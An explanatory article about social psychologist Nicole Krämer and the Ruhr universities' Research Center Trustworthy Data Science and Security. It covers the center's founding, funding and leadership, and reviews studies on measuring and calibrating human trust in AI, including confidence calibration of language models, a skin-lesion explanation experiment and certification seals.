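# Nicole Krämer and the Research Center Trustworthy Data Science and Security

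## The research center and Krämer's part in founding and leading it

Nicole Krämer is a professor of social psychology at the University of Duisburg-Essen in western Germany. She studies how people deal with social media and misinformation, and how they behave towards robots and artificial agents, which are software that talks or acts somewhat like a person. She helped found the Research Center Trustworthy Data Science and Security (RC Trust), heads its research on human trust in AI, and has directed the center since the end of October 2025.

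Three neighbouring universities run RC Trust together: Ruhr University Bochum, TU Dortmund University and the University of Duisburg-Essen. They have been partners since 2007 as the University Alliance Ruhr (UA Ruhr). In 2021 they began to set up the Research Alliance Ruhr, a group of four research centers and one college. RC Trust is its center for digital technology. The other three centers work on health, chemistry and energy materials, and the college works on the social sciences and humanities.

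### What the center means by trust

Research on trust in machines distinguishes between trust, reliance and trustworthiness. Trust is a user's attitude that a system will help to achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the user could lose something. Reliance is what the user then does, such as following a recommendation or handing over a task. Trustworthiness is how reliable and capable the system actually is. Researchers call trust calibrated when it matches the system's trustworthiness, overtrust when it is higher, and undertrust when it is lower.

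RC Trust illustrates both failures with accidents. Planes have crashed after people ignored an intelligent warning system, which is undertrust. Autonomous cars have killed pedestrians when the person in the driver's seat relied too much on the car, which is overtrust. Both examples describe reliance, and the attitude behind it is inferred. A pilot might ignore an alarm out of distrust or because three other alarms are sounding. RC Trust draws on earlier automation research, such as Lee and See (2004), and treats trust as the central variable behind both refusing to use AI and using it too much. The center holds that either can do a person as much harm as the other.

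So the center has to narrow the gap between how trustworthy an AI system seems and how trustworthy it is, not simply make people trust AI more. When users trust a system too much, engineers can improve it or users can learn to judge it more accurately. When they trust it too little, only their judgment needs to change, and improving the system without improving its reputation would widen the gap. This is a fair argument for putting psychologists and engineers in one center.

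### The four research areas

RC Trust divides its work among four areas. Emmanuel Müller, a professor of data science at TU Dortmund, leads Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning, which focuses on the models themselves. It addresses problems such as biased training data, decisions that people cannot interpret, and adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input to make a model fail. Müller's own research includes explainable AI, methods that show how a model works or why it gave a particular output.

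The Dortmund statistician Markus Pauly leads the research area Data Science and Statistical Learning. Machine learning often aims at one accurate prediction, and Pauly's group estimates how far off that prediction may be, for instance by giving a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability. The group also studies whether a pattern in data reflects a cause or only an association. Calibration depends on this work because users can hardly match their trust to a system's reliability if nobody has estimated it.

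The Cybersecurity and Privacy area covers protection against attackers. An accurate, well-understood model can still be unsafe to use if an intruder can subvert it or steal the data behind it. The area includes cryptographers who develop algorithms to withstand quantum computers, hardware and software researchers, and specialists in law and policy. They aim to build security and privacy into systems from the design stage. They also work with psychologists and economists, because a secure product helps little if people find it too hard to use.

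Krämer heads Psychology and Social Sciences, which studies how people understand, judge and use AI systems. Her group examines how a system's design, differences between individuals, and the context of use influence trust. It also examines how closely trust is related to understanding how the system works. Most of the studies are experiments, and some are qualitative. The group uses the results to design interventions intended to bring trust to a warranted level.

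Like Krämer, Müller calls for fundamental research on calibrated trust, and asks for machine learning that people perceive as trustworthy and that is also technically reliable. The term has since spread through the center, where it is used a little more loosely. RC Trust's *How responsible AI research takes shape* (2026), an account of the center's April 2026 retreat, describes calibrated trust as the ability to understand when trust in AI is justified and when skepticism is necessary. This definition treats it as a skill of the user, whereas the psychologists define it as a match between two quantities, which researchers can try to measure against each other.

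### From a competition of ideas to a research center

The center grew out of the Ruhr Conference, an initiative that the government of North Rhine-Westphalia started in 2018 to help the old coal and steel region redevelop. The government held more than 50 events in 2019 to gather proposals. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *75 Million Euros to the UA Ruhr for New Research Centers*, the winning proposal was to create internationally visible research centers across the UA Ruhr's sites.

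In November 2020, the state government made up to 75 million euros available over four years for the concept while it was still under evaluation (Ruhr University Bochum, *Change through science*, 2020). At the state's request, the German Council of Science and Humanities, which advises German governments on research policy, was examining the concept and its feasibility (Ministerium für Kultur und Wissenschaft des Landes Nordrhein-Westfalen, 2020). In December, the three universities presented their plan to a team of experts that the council had assembled, and the team voted overwhelmingly in favour. On 17 March 2021, the government announced that it would support four research centers and a college, again with up to 75 million euros.

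UA Ruhr's *Visit by Parliamentary State Secretary Josef Hovenjürgen*, a later report from June 2024, gives a larger sum of 123 million euros for the years 2022 to 2025. This sum includes the first year of permanent funding. UA Ruhr's *Annual Review 2025* (2025) reports about 75 million for the development phase from 2022 to 2024 and a permanent 48 million a year from 2025, which together make 123 million by the end of 2025. Both the smaller and the larger sum cover all five institutions of the Research Alliance Ruhr, and the announcements give no separate figure for RC Trust.

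Sources differ on when the center was founded. The UA Ruhr gives the year as 2021, as does the Lamarr Institute's *Research Center Trustworthy Data Science and Security (RC Trust)* (2025), the notice for a talk by Müller. But *Start of the Lecture Series on Trust in Digital Technologies* (2022), a report by HGI, an IT security institute at Bochum, describes the center as "founded this year", meaning 2022.

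Two signings, some months apart, best explain why the founding can be dated to either 2021, when the contract was signed, or 2022, when the funding was awarded and work began. In a circular to their staff, *Rundmail der UA Ruhr-Rektoren*, the three rectors, Bayer, Schölmerich and Radtke, wrote that they had signed the founding contract for the Research Alliance Ruhr the day before. The online version is undated, but it mentions the favourable review "in March", and Axel Schölmerich led Ruhr University Bochum only until November 2021, as UA Ruhr's *Jahresrückblick 2021* (2021) notes, so the contract dates from 2021. On 10 February 2022, the rectors, with Martin Paul now in Schölmerich's place, signed a cooperation agreement, and the state's premier and science minister handed over the letter awarding the 75 million. The science ministry announced this in *Ruhrgebiets-Universitäten unterzeichnen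 Kooperationsvertrag zum Aufbau von vier Research Centern und eines Colleges* (2022), adding that the universities would work together in the new alliance with immediate effect.

### Krämer's offices

RC Trust's profile *Prof. Nicole Krämer* lists her as one of the center's four founding members, along with Müller, Pauly and Christof Paar of Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy. On 23 May 2022 she and Müller gave the opening keynote of the center's lecture series in Bochum and presented its goals to young researchers.

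Sources differ on the four's titles. HGI's report on that lecture names all of them as "founding directors". Two years later the UA Ruhr gave only Müller that title and put Krämer, Pauly and Paar in his "founding team". RC Trust also calls Müller the founding director. The rectors' circular suggests that several professors originally shared the title, since the rectors expected 17 founding directors to build up the Research Alliance Ruhr, or three or four for each of its five institutions. The health center, One Health Ruhr, still had three in 2025. Müller, however, ran RC Trust as director from 2022, and later writers seem to have used "founding director" to mean the center's first director. This is an inference, but it explains all the versions without assuming that anyone lost an office.

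By June 2024 Krämer sat on the center's Scientific Board. As a board member, she received Josef Hovenjürgen, the state's parliamentary secretary for the Ruhr region, together with Müller and the Dortmund rector. She also heads Psychology and Social Sciences, but RC Trust doesn't give a start date for that role.

Müller was still director on 4 September 2025, when he presented the center at a Lamarr Institute event. The Scientific Board then elected Krämer to succeed him, and the Research Alliance Ruhr (RAR) Board confirmed the choice. RC Trust announced the appointment on 4 November 2025 in *Professor Nicole Krämer appointed as new Director, succeeding Professor Emmanuel Müller* (2025), but the UA Ruhr dates the handover to the end of October. On 3 November, Krämer spoke at the center's public opening in Dortmund, where the program, RC Trust's *Grand Opening* (2025), lists her talk as "Vision".

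RC Trust gave no reason for the change, and nothing in the announcement suggests a break. Krämer thanked Müller for building the center, called the directorship a "service" to it and said she hoped to continue on the same path. Müller stayed on the Scientific Board. UA Ruhr's page on the center, *Trustworthy Data Science and Security*, lists a board of five: Krämer, Müller, Nils Köbis, Daniel Neider and Muhammad Bilal Zafar. It lists Pauly and Paar as research professors. In 2026 the center began calling Krämer "Scientific Director", probably to distinguish her post from that of its managing director, Michel Lang.

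### How large the center is

The plan in May 2022 was to hire 12 more professors, with their research groups, over the next three years. By June 2024 the center had filled eight of 15 new professorships. At the opening in November 2025, RC Trust (2025) reported that it had filled 12 research professorships and one junior professorship, and that it had four Young Investigator Groups (small teams under early-career researchers), 11 postdocs and 32 doctoral researchers.

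These counts may not all measure the same thing. The UA Ruhr's page on the center lists 13 professors, but four are the founders, who already held posts in the region, leaving nine newcomers. Either the list is incomplete or the 12 filled professorships include some of the founders' own. If all 12 went to newcomers, the center reached the number planned in 2022 about half a year late, but if only nine did, it was still three short.

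Recruitment across the whole Research Alliance Ruhr has also taken longer than originally scheduled. The plan was for full operation by 2025. In December 2024 there were 27 newly appointed professors, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Better together* (2024). A year later the UA Ruhr had filled 35 of more than 50 planned posts.

Three professors joined RC Trust in 2025. Giulia Barbareschi works on inclusive technology in Duisburg-Essen, Sven Mayer on interaction between humans and AI in Dortmund, and Rebekah Overdorf on the security and trustworthiness of online information in Bochum. Krämer's group is no longer the only one at the center studying the people who use AI, so an RC Trust finding on how people treat AI may come from another group.

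Since its opening, the center has reported individual appointments but no new total. RC Trust's *Three opportunities to shape trustworthy research* (2026) advertised a further professorship, in human-centered security at Bochum. Marjolein Fokkema took up a chair of computational statistics in Dortmund in August 2026, and UA Ruhr's *New Professor Connects Statistics, Psychology, and Machine Learning* describes her as affiliated with RC Trust. It is unclear whether her chair is one of the 15 planned professorships.

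### Her first year as director

No published account credits Krämer with a particular decision as director, such as a new research priority, a reorganisation or a shift of money. The center has, however, documented her work as its public representative. RC Trust's *When children befriend AI, trust and protection must go hand in hand* (2025) covers the keynote on young people and AI that she gave at a European Commission workshop in Seville nine days after the opening. RC Trust's *When AI advises consumers* (2026) covers a March 2026 panel on chatbots and consumers at a state ministry in Düsseldorf. In November 2026 RC Trust reported that she had joined an expert meeting in Tokyo on safe, privacy-preserving AI, and later that month it published news of her talk at a regional chamber of industry and commerce.

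In her first months, the center opened its internal newsletter to outside readers. RC Trust's *Newsletter 2026_02* (2026) explains the change but does not attribute it to her. The University of Duisburg-Essen's advertisement *Junior research group leader on human AI interaction*, with a February 2026 deadline, is better evidence of a personal role, because applicants were to write to Krämer directly. In its May newsletter, RC Trust (2026) then welcomed a new Young Investigator Group at Duisburg-Essen, Human Factors in AI Systems, led by Magdalena Wischnewski, who has studied trust in certified AI systems with Krämer. The timing and subject suggest that this was the advertised post. However, the application address does not show who made the choice, or whether Krämer acted as director or as the professor in whose field the group would work.

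## How calibrated trust is measured and influenced

*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023), which laid early groundwork for Krämer's research area, reviews studies that tried to calibrate people's trust in automated systems. The last literature search was on 22 November 2022, eight days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most of the systems studied were older kinds of automation, such as baggage-screening aids, alarms, robots and self-driving cars in simulators. Only 13 papers clearly involved machine learning or AI.

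The search found over 1,000 papers, and the review includes 96 of them. Three coders first judged the same 12% of the candidates independently and agreed well (0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). A single coder then sorted the rest. Some papers contained more than one study. The 40 online studies had an average of 232 participants, and the 61 laboratory studies had an average of 72. None took place in the field, where people use a system for their own purposes.

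Few studies recruited experts, even for tasks that professionals normally do. Much of the evidence therefore comes from students and paid online participants who had little to lose, although trust by definition involves the possibility of loss. Some researchers tried to give participants a stake by paying them for good performance.

Only two of the 96 papers dealt with medicine, partly because the survey excluded the many health studies that tried to raise trust without checking whether the system deserved it. For example, an explanation of a diagnostic program's results might make doctors trust the program more. If the program is often wrong, the explanation has made matters worse, but a study that measures only the doctors' trust would not reveal the problem. Wischnewski and colleagues speculate that health researchers try to raise trust because people generally trust automation too little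 in health care.

### Trust, reliance and the steps of a study

To study calibration, researchers set or measure what the system can do, measure how much people trust it, and compare the two.

Most of the surveyed studies set the system's ability at a fixed level. Jing Chen and colleagues, for instance, gave participants systems that were right 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Others changed the conditions, as when Helldin and colleagues put people in a driving simulator where snow made the automated car less reliable.

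For the second step, researchers can ask people about their trust or observe their behavior. Sixteen studies used a questionnaire called the Trust in Automation Scale, and others asked a single question, which is quicker but less reliable. Behavioral measures include how often people follow a recommendation and how many errors they make. Researchers most often combined self-reports with behavioral measures. A few also recorded brain activity or eye movements.

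The two kinds of measure correspond roughly to trust and reliance, which can differ. People may use a system they distrust because their employer requires it, or trust a system and still do the work themselves. The survey blurs this distinction a little by calling behavior "demonstrated" trust, though it warns that behavior need not result from trust.

Wischnewski and colleagues also draw a more philosophical distinction between reliance and trust. People rely on objects and don't feel betrayed when an object fails, whereas trust involves ascribing intentions to the other party. Since users often treat machines as if they were human, they can go from relying on machines to trusting them. This differs from the distinction between attitude and behavior, and the experiments mostly measure behavior.

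### Three ways of comparing

Researchers most often compare a group that uses a reliable system with a group that uses an unreliable one. If the first group reports more trust, the researchers conclude that people's trust is calibrated.

Wischnewski and colleagues object that a relative measure shows that people can tell two systems apart, but not whether they trust either of them too much. They give no numbers, but suppose two systems are right 90% and 60% of the time, and users estimate 95% and 85%. The users' trust would count as calibrated in a group comparison because they ranked the systems correctly, even though they overrate the better system by 5 points and the worse one by 25.

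A second method is to correlate trust with reliability across several levels of reliability. According to the survey, this is better than a group comparison, but it can fail in the same way. If a third invented system is right 75% of the time and users put it at 90%, the estimates are now 85%, 90% and 95% for systems that are right 60%, 75% and 90% of the time. The correlation is perfect, because each 15-point step in reliability brings a 5-point step in trust, yet users overrate all three systems. Merritt and colleagues, who used a measure of this kind, acknowledged that people whose trust changes a great deal with reliability may be overreacting.

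The third method, used in 18 of the papers, measures how far people's behavior departs from ideal reliance. Jensen and colleagues asked participants to find dangerous vehicles in a set of images, which they could check themselves or leave to an automated aid. Participants earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the researchers could calculate the best number of images to delegate. Participants who delegated more or fewer than that had relied on the aid too much or too little.

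This method identifies errors in both directions, but the ideal depends on how good the user is. Suppose that only accuracy counts and that the users in the invented example are right 70% of the time on their own. They should delegate everything to the 90% system and nothing to the 60% system. Because they believe both systems are better than themselves, they delegate to both, which reveals the second mistake. If they are right only half the time on their own, delegating to both is ideal, and an error of 25 points does not show in their behavior. The method also requires that users can accept or reject individual outputs, so it is hard to apply when someone hands over a whole task. With a self-driving car, for example, researchers can at most observe when the person takes back control.

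None of the three methods measures the gap between trust and capability because, as Wischnewski and colleagues explain, the two lie on different scales. A score of four out of five on a trust questionnaire doesn't mean that the person expects the system to be right 80% of the time.

Later researchers have partly avoided this problem by expressing both quantities in the same unit. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), participants judged how likely a language model's answers were to be correct, and the researchers compared these judgments with the model's actual accuracy. Participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a test system for calibration that subtracts an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness from an estimate of the person's trust and sets a threshold for an acceptable difference.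 With a threshold of 10 points, the invented users would be well calibrated on the 90% system and overtrust the 60% one. However, expected accuracy is only part of trust, since someone may think a system is right 95% of the time and still refuse to let it decide.

Questionnaires alone cannot show whether people's trust in a system is warranted. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) tried to find cut-off points for a trust scale. They surveyed 938 people who had watched videos about face recognition, used either by the police or for payments. They treated moderate to high trust as the target and complete trust as a possible sign of overtrust. But they didn't measure how well the systems worked, so the cut-offs can flag an unusual answer but can't show that it is wrong. They advise interpreting scores in context.

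Measures of reliance have improved more. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of people who received advice from AI. In 20 of them, participants made a decision, saw the advice and could then change their minds. When a person and the AI give the same correct answer, older measures count this as appropriate reliance, although the person may have ignored the advice. Ten of the studies used newer measures, which count only cases where the person's first decision differed from the AI's advice, and record whether the person switched to good advice and resisted bad advice. Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust scores do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), however, researchers still measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for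 example by counting how often people follow the AI.

### Ways of influencing trust

Wischnewski and colleagues classify attempts to calibrate trust along four dimensions, which can overlap in a single design.

Designers can inform people before, during or after their use of a system. Khastgir and colleagues told people beforehand what an automated vehicle could and could not do. Trust rose for both a more and a less capable vehicle, and the less capable one had fewer accidents. The accident result is the better evidence, since higher trust in a weak system is not in itself an improvement. During use, designers can display the system's confidence beside each output.

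Accurate information about a system's limits can produce warranted trust. A human-like appearance can produce unwarranted trust, because it can raise trust without making the system more reliable, as de Visser and colleagues found with more human-like agents. The survey groups reputation with human-like appearance, which seems too strict, because a system can earn a good reputation by working well.

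Measures to calibrate trust can be static, giving everyone the same information, or adaptive, responding to how each person uses the system. Okamura and Yamada tested an adaptive measure in a pothole-spotting task. A cue appeared only when participants relied on the system while its accuracy was low, or didn't rely on it while its accuracy was high. These participants did better than others who saw information about the system's performance all the time.

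Information meant to calibrate users' trust can describe a system's capabilities or its process. A reliability figure shows how well the system performs. An explanation describes how it reached a result, and users have to work out what that implies about its performance. Experts can probably do this better than laypeople.

Without any help, people usually noticed that one system was more reliable than another, but some studies found that they trusted poor systems too much and good ones too little. They were also slow to adjust. In one experiment, people who saw a system's reliability fall from 100% to 80% judged it less reliable than did people who had seen 80% throughout, while a rise in reliability brought no comparable gain in trust. False alarms damaged trust more than missed dangers did.

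In several studies, confidence displays and updates on reliability helped people calibrate their trust, though some displays added to their workload. People also trusted uncertainty cues too much when the cues were unreliable, so anyone who adds a warning or a confidence figure has to calibrate people's trust in that as well. Findings on explanations were mixed.

The paper ends by advising researchers and designers to look for signs that a particular user trusts the system too much or too little. It also advises them to decide whether the user will work alongside the system or hand the task over to it, which requires more trust. The authors recommend combining established questionnaires with behavioral measures, and using expert participants where the task calls for them, or at least including a training phase. They see the most promise in adaptive designs, which place less of the burden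 on the user.

The survey matches trust only to a system's performance, although how the system works and what its makers intend also affect trust. It also relies on experiments in which the researchers usually set the machine's reliability. An adaptive cue like Okamura and Yamada's works only if the designer knows when the system is accurate, and outside the laboratory someone has to determine that.

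### Measuring what the system deserves

In the interview *Let's Talk AI with Nicole Krämer* (Krämer and Steffen), Krämer calls measuring a system's trustworthiness "the first problem that needs to be solved" and says it is "not trivial". She hopes that researchers can find such measurements "for any given system", and gives formal verification and measures of uncertainty as examples.

Formal verification means proving that a system meets a stated condition for every input in a given range, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs that someone tries. For an image classifier, the condition might be that no tiny change to the pixels can alter its answer. A verification program proves the condition, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time.

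*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the method has come. The networks in the competition ranged from a few hundred adjustable values, or parameters, to 138 million, while large language models can have hundreds of billions. The competition included transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, but the team that supplied them had cut them down to two or three layers, and they classified only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. Ladner and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks an open problem.

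Size may prove a smaller obstacle than writing the condition to be verified in mathematical form. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used an AI coding tool to build the second-placed program in two months, so verification software may now improve quickly. But someone must first write the condition as a formula, which is possible for "the aircraft's controller keeps its output within these limits", while nobody has a comparable formula for "the chatbot's medical advice is sound".

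Uncertainty measures are easier to apply to a chatbot. The simplest is to prompt the model for the probability that its answer is correct. Of the answers given a probability of 80%, about 80% should be correct. Researchers also call this calibration, but it compares the model's confidence with its accuracy and doesn't measure the user's trust.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models' stated confidence was 88%, and their answers were right 79% of the time. The error changed with the task, so subtracting nine points from a chatbot's stated confidence would not reliably correct it. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In one task, they estimated the age at which a person would die. Their average confidence that an estimate was within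 a year was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%.

Models also differ widely. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. Someone who guesses among four options and honestly states 25% each time can expect 0.1875. The best two models scored 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105, but five of the 15 did worse than the honest guesser. The researchers stress that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Their evidence for this is weak, since the two models have the same score to three decimal places and the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. The five models that scored worse than the guesser are stronger evidence that a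 capable model can state misleading confidence.

A model can be well calibrated on average and still give incoherent probabilities, because its errors can cancel out over a large test. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) found that models gave lower confidence to logically easier questions 31% of the time. Coherent probabilities would never be lower for the easier question.

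So can one figure express how reliable a general-purpose chatbot is? Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, came close to calculating one. They tested 15 models as agents, meaning that the models carried out tasks with tools such as a web browser, and divided reliability into four parts:

- consistency, or whether repeated attempts give the same result;
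- robustness to faults and rewording;
- predictability, or whether stated confidence indicates success;
- safety, or how often and how badly the agent breaks rules.

Under their consistency formula, two agents that each succeed 80% of the time can get very different scores. An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest gets the top score of 1. An agent that solves each task on four out of five attempts scores 0.36. A user can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but the second is equally likely to fail on any task.

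Rabanser and colleagues average three of the parts into an overall score. They leave safety out because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would look excellent on average. They also advise people to examine the separate measures that matter for their own use. Over two years of new models, the overall score improved moderately on customer-service tasks and hardly at all on open-ended research tasks.

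A single figure makes more sense for a narrow system. In *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness*, Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025) rate how well the people responsible for a system have established its trustworthiness for a particular task. They compared ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4 and used to answer questions about nuclear science, with a specialized model that detects earthquake waves in Italian data. The earthquake model got the higher rating for knowledge of its performance because its developers had measured it on that task, where it found about 80% of the waves, give or take five percentage points. ChatGPT had good results on general science tests, but these could only be assumed to carry over to nuclear science. GPT-4 is long out of date, but a newer model's general score needs the same assumption.

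If a chatbot is right on 95% of easy questions and 55% of hard ones (these numbers are also invented), a user who asks equally many of each and expects 75% accuracy throughout has the right level of trust on average. But that trust is 20 points too low for the easy questions and 20 too high for the hard ones. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) defines calibration as trust and reliance that follow a system's actual capability under the conditions users meet, whatever their overall level of trust. Krämer's hope of a measurement for any given system is realistic if each measurement is also specific to a task, so someone who asks a chatbot about a rash and a lease would need two.

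## What experiments show about explanations, warnings and quality labels

Researchers in Krämer's area ask whether people have to understand an AI system to trust it appropriately. Krämer and Steffen discuss two kinds of understanding, knowing how a system works in general and knowing why it gave a particular answer. Krämer's example of general knowledge is that ChatGPT uses statistics to predict the most probable next word. She thinks most people probably don't know much about this. But users who do know it still can't work out from it how often ChatGPT is right about tax law.

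Krämer's group has chosen more practical lessons for preschool children. She and Natalia Szymczyk are responsible for the Duisburg-Essen part of KIKI, a project that began in January 2025. The University of Duisburg-Essen says the project should teach children that AI systems do not work like humans, can produce false information, and collect private data unnoticed. The group plans experiments to test the teaching materials. Colleagues at RC Trust have already tested on adults a warning about an AI system's mistakes.

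### The skin-lesion experiment

Alfio Ventura, Tim Katzke, Jan Corazza and Mustafa Yalçıner published *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* in May 2026. All four work at RC Trust, which funded the study. The team used a questionnaire that Krämer helped develop, but she is not an author.

In an online study in October 2025, 418 people in the UK judged the output of an AI model that distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. The researchers balanced the sample by sex, age and region, but two thirds of the participants had a university degree.

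Each participant saw 15 cases. Each case included a close-up image of the skin, a melanoma score from 0 to 100, and a map of the areas that had most influenced the model, with an expert's outline of the lesion. It also included a reliability score from 0 to 100, which was low when the image was unlike those in the model's training data. A high melanoma score could appear alongside a low reliability score, as in one case where the scores were 98 and 11.

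For each case, participants used sliders to rate their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its probable accuracy. The 10% of participants who estimated accuracy best could earn a £1.50 bonus, which did not depend on how much they trusted the AI.

The researchers randomly varied the introduction and the set of cases. The introduction came in five versions. Four included example predictions, and one of these also included a warning that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction, even though the lesion was the same. The five sets of cases were partly chosen at random, so the AI did better in some than in others. Every set contained at least one missed melanoma and one false alarm.

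To measure calibration, Ventura and colleagues combined each participant's ratings across the 15 cases and calculated how far the result was from six benchmarks of the AI's performance. One benchmark was the model's overall accuracy, which participants had learned beforehand. Others were based on the cases the participant saw, such as the share of correct predictions or the share of melanomas the AI caught. For example, if the AI was right in 12 of 15 cases, or 80%, and a participant's ratings averaged 70, that participant was 10 points off the benchmark for correct predictions.

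As with the chatbot that does better on easy questions than on hard ones, people's average trust can match a system's accuracy even when they trust individual predictions too much or too little. In the 15-case example, someone who gave every case a rating of 80 would appear perfectly calibrated, despite trusting the three wrong predictions as much as the 12 right ones.

### A warning that went with higher trust

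The table gives the average trust rating for each introduction, calculated from the researchers' statistical model before adjusting for factors such as prior knowledge.

| Introduction | Trust rating (0–100) |
|---|---|
| No example predictions | 66.8 |
| Two confident predictions | 69.8 |
| Two unconfident predictions | 71.3 |
| One confident and one unconfident prediction | 71.2 |
| One of each, plus the warning | 73.1 |

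People who read the warning trusted the AI 6.3 points more than people who saw no examples, and rated its accuracy 5.9 points higher. Both differences stayed above five points after the researchers allowed for prior knowledge and general willingness to trust AI. None of the other introductions differed significantly from the one without examples. Whether the examples showed the AI at its most or least confident also made no clear difference.

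The warning didn't lower trust, perhaps because people took the openness about flaws as a sign of honesty or felt better informed. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that only disclosing limitations reliably affected calibration in the case ratings. The warning group differed significantly from the group without examples on three of the six benchmarks for trust and four for estimated accuracy, but they also call the differences "inconsistent". An effect on calibration is not necessarily an improvement. For example, a rise from 67 to 73 is a move towards a benchmark of 75 but away from one of 65.

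It is also doubtful that the warning caused the difference. The warning group had also seen two examples, so it should be compared with the people who saw the same kinds of example but no warning. These two groups differed by only about two points for trust and three for estimated accuracy, and neither difference is statistically significant. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that a fuller introduction raises trust a little, but much weaker evidence that a warning does.

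### The cases and the effect of experience

The cases seemed to matter far more than the introduction. On average, the set of cases explained 30.6% of the variation in how far people's trust was from the benchmarks, and the introduction added 3.2%. Ventura and colleagues infer that participants noticed how well the AI performed on their cases.

However, the set of cases could explain a lot of this variation even if nobody noticed how often the AI was right. Suppose everyone rates the AI at 70, and it is right 60% of the time in one set and 75% in another. Ratings are then off by 10 points for everyone with the first set and by five points for everyone with the second. The set explains all the variation in calibration because people didn't adjust their ratings to the AI's accuracy.

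The trust ratings are better evidence of what participants noticed. The set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation in the ratings, and the introduction explained a further 5.4%. Participants seemed to respond to the cases, but only about as much as to the introduction.

The researchers had also expected calibration to improve with experience, but found no sign that it did. Trust fell by about 0.2 points per case, or roughly three points over the whole task, but this decline was no longer significant once they accounted for the introduction. They could not fit a reliable statistical model of calibration over time, so it remains unclear whether people improved.

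Participants also had little to learn from, because only the researchers knew which predictions were correct. A patient who uses a skin-checking app and later gets a laboratory result can check whether the app was right. The finding suggests that people do not quickly calibrate their trust in an AI system by using it without feedback, but experience with feedback might still help.

Ventura and colleagues acknowledge that the scenario was artificial and that skin cancer may have felt remote to many participants. A small bonus is also a poor substitute for a patient's worry. Participants only gave ratings and never had to decide whether to follow the AI or see a doctor, so the study measured trust and provides no direct evidence about reliance.

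### The Trust in AI Scale

Participants also completed a questionnaire, the Trust in AI Scale, before and after the cases. Wischnewski, Doebler and Krämer (2025) describe how they developed it in *Development and validation of the Trust in AI Scale (TAIS)*. They gave 883 people 57 questions drawn from theory and older scales, then cut the number to 30 using factor analysis, which finds groups of questions that people tend to answer alike.

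A second study with 1,204 people supported the structure they had found. The scale measures overall trust and five specific aspects: the system's perceived ability, integrity, transparency and lack of bias, and the user's vigilance. Older trust scales correlated mainly with the overall score and only weakly with some of the specific aspects, especially vigilance. The researchers see this as evidence that the new scale measures parts of trust that the older ones miss.

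Answers to the scale are consistent. Wischnewski, Beisemann and colleagues (2024), including Krämer, reported reliabilities of 0.76 to 0.96 (1 would be perfect consistency) for the groups of five questions in an earlier version. In the skin-lesion experiment, the full scale's reliability was 0.92 before the task and 0.93 after it.

But the average score in that experiment barely changed, from 3.93 out of 5 before the 15 cases to 3.89 afterwards, and the set of cases explained only 0.2% of the variation in the final scores. The scale may not be at fault. People can learn little about a system's integrity or bias from 15 predictions without the answers, so they had little reason to change their minds. Still, researchers who want to measure calibration to particular outputs need ratings of those outputs as well.

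In the skin-lesion experiment, participants barely distinguished between trust, trustworthiness and estimated accuracy in their ratings, with correlations between the three ranging from 0.87 to 0.93. Laypeople may treat trust and trustworthiness as the same thing, although researchers distinguish them.

People's general willingness to trust AI did predict their scores on the scale. Each extra point on a five-point measure of this willingness went with about nine more points on the Trust in AI Scale, if its scores run from 0 to 100, and about three more points in the case ratings. Krämer has studied such differences between people with Alisa Küper in *Psychological Traits and Appropriate Reliance* (2024), which the University of Duisburg-Essen lists under WisPerMed, a research training group on AI in personalized medicine. If people start from such different levels of trust, an introduction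 that raises everyone's trust will help wary people but push trusting people further into overtrust.

### Certification labels

A certification label, or seal, spares users the work of judging a system, because someone else has checked it. In *In seal we trust?*, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) tested online whether seals increase trust in AI systems, and asked participants what they expected from a seal. In general the seals made no difference to trust, but they did increase it among people who trusted the issuing institution.

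This last result is plausible, but it may partly reflect a general willingness to trust, since someone who readily trusts an inspection agency may readily trust an AI system too.

The participants most wanted verification, even though the seals for verification were the ones they understood least, so people can want a guarantee that they don't understand.

In *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues then tested whether such a guarantee affects trust. RC Trust funded the study. Krämer is not an author, but she supervised Wischnewski's earlier doctorate on misinformation. The researchers asked 520 people to imagine inheriting money that an adviser could invest for them. One group had an automated adviser and was told nothing more about it. A second group had an automated adviser that a reliable agency had certified as unbiased, and a third had one with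 a mathematical proof that it respected customers' preferences. The fourth group had a certified human adviser.

Such a proof could show, for instance, that the program recommends a low-risk portfolio to every risk-averse customer. The researchers expected trust to be lowest without any check, higher with a certificate and highest with a proof.

Neither the certificate nor the proof had much effect on trust or on how dependable the adviser seemed, but people's impression of how well they understood the adviser did change. This counts against the idea that feeling better informed is enough to change trust.

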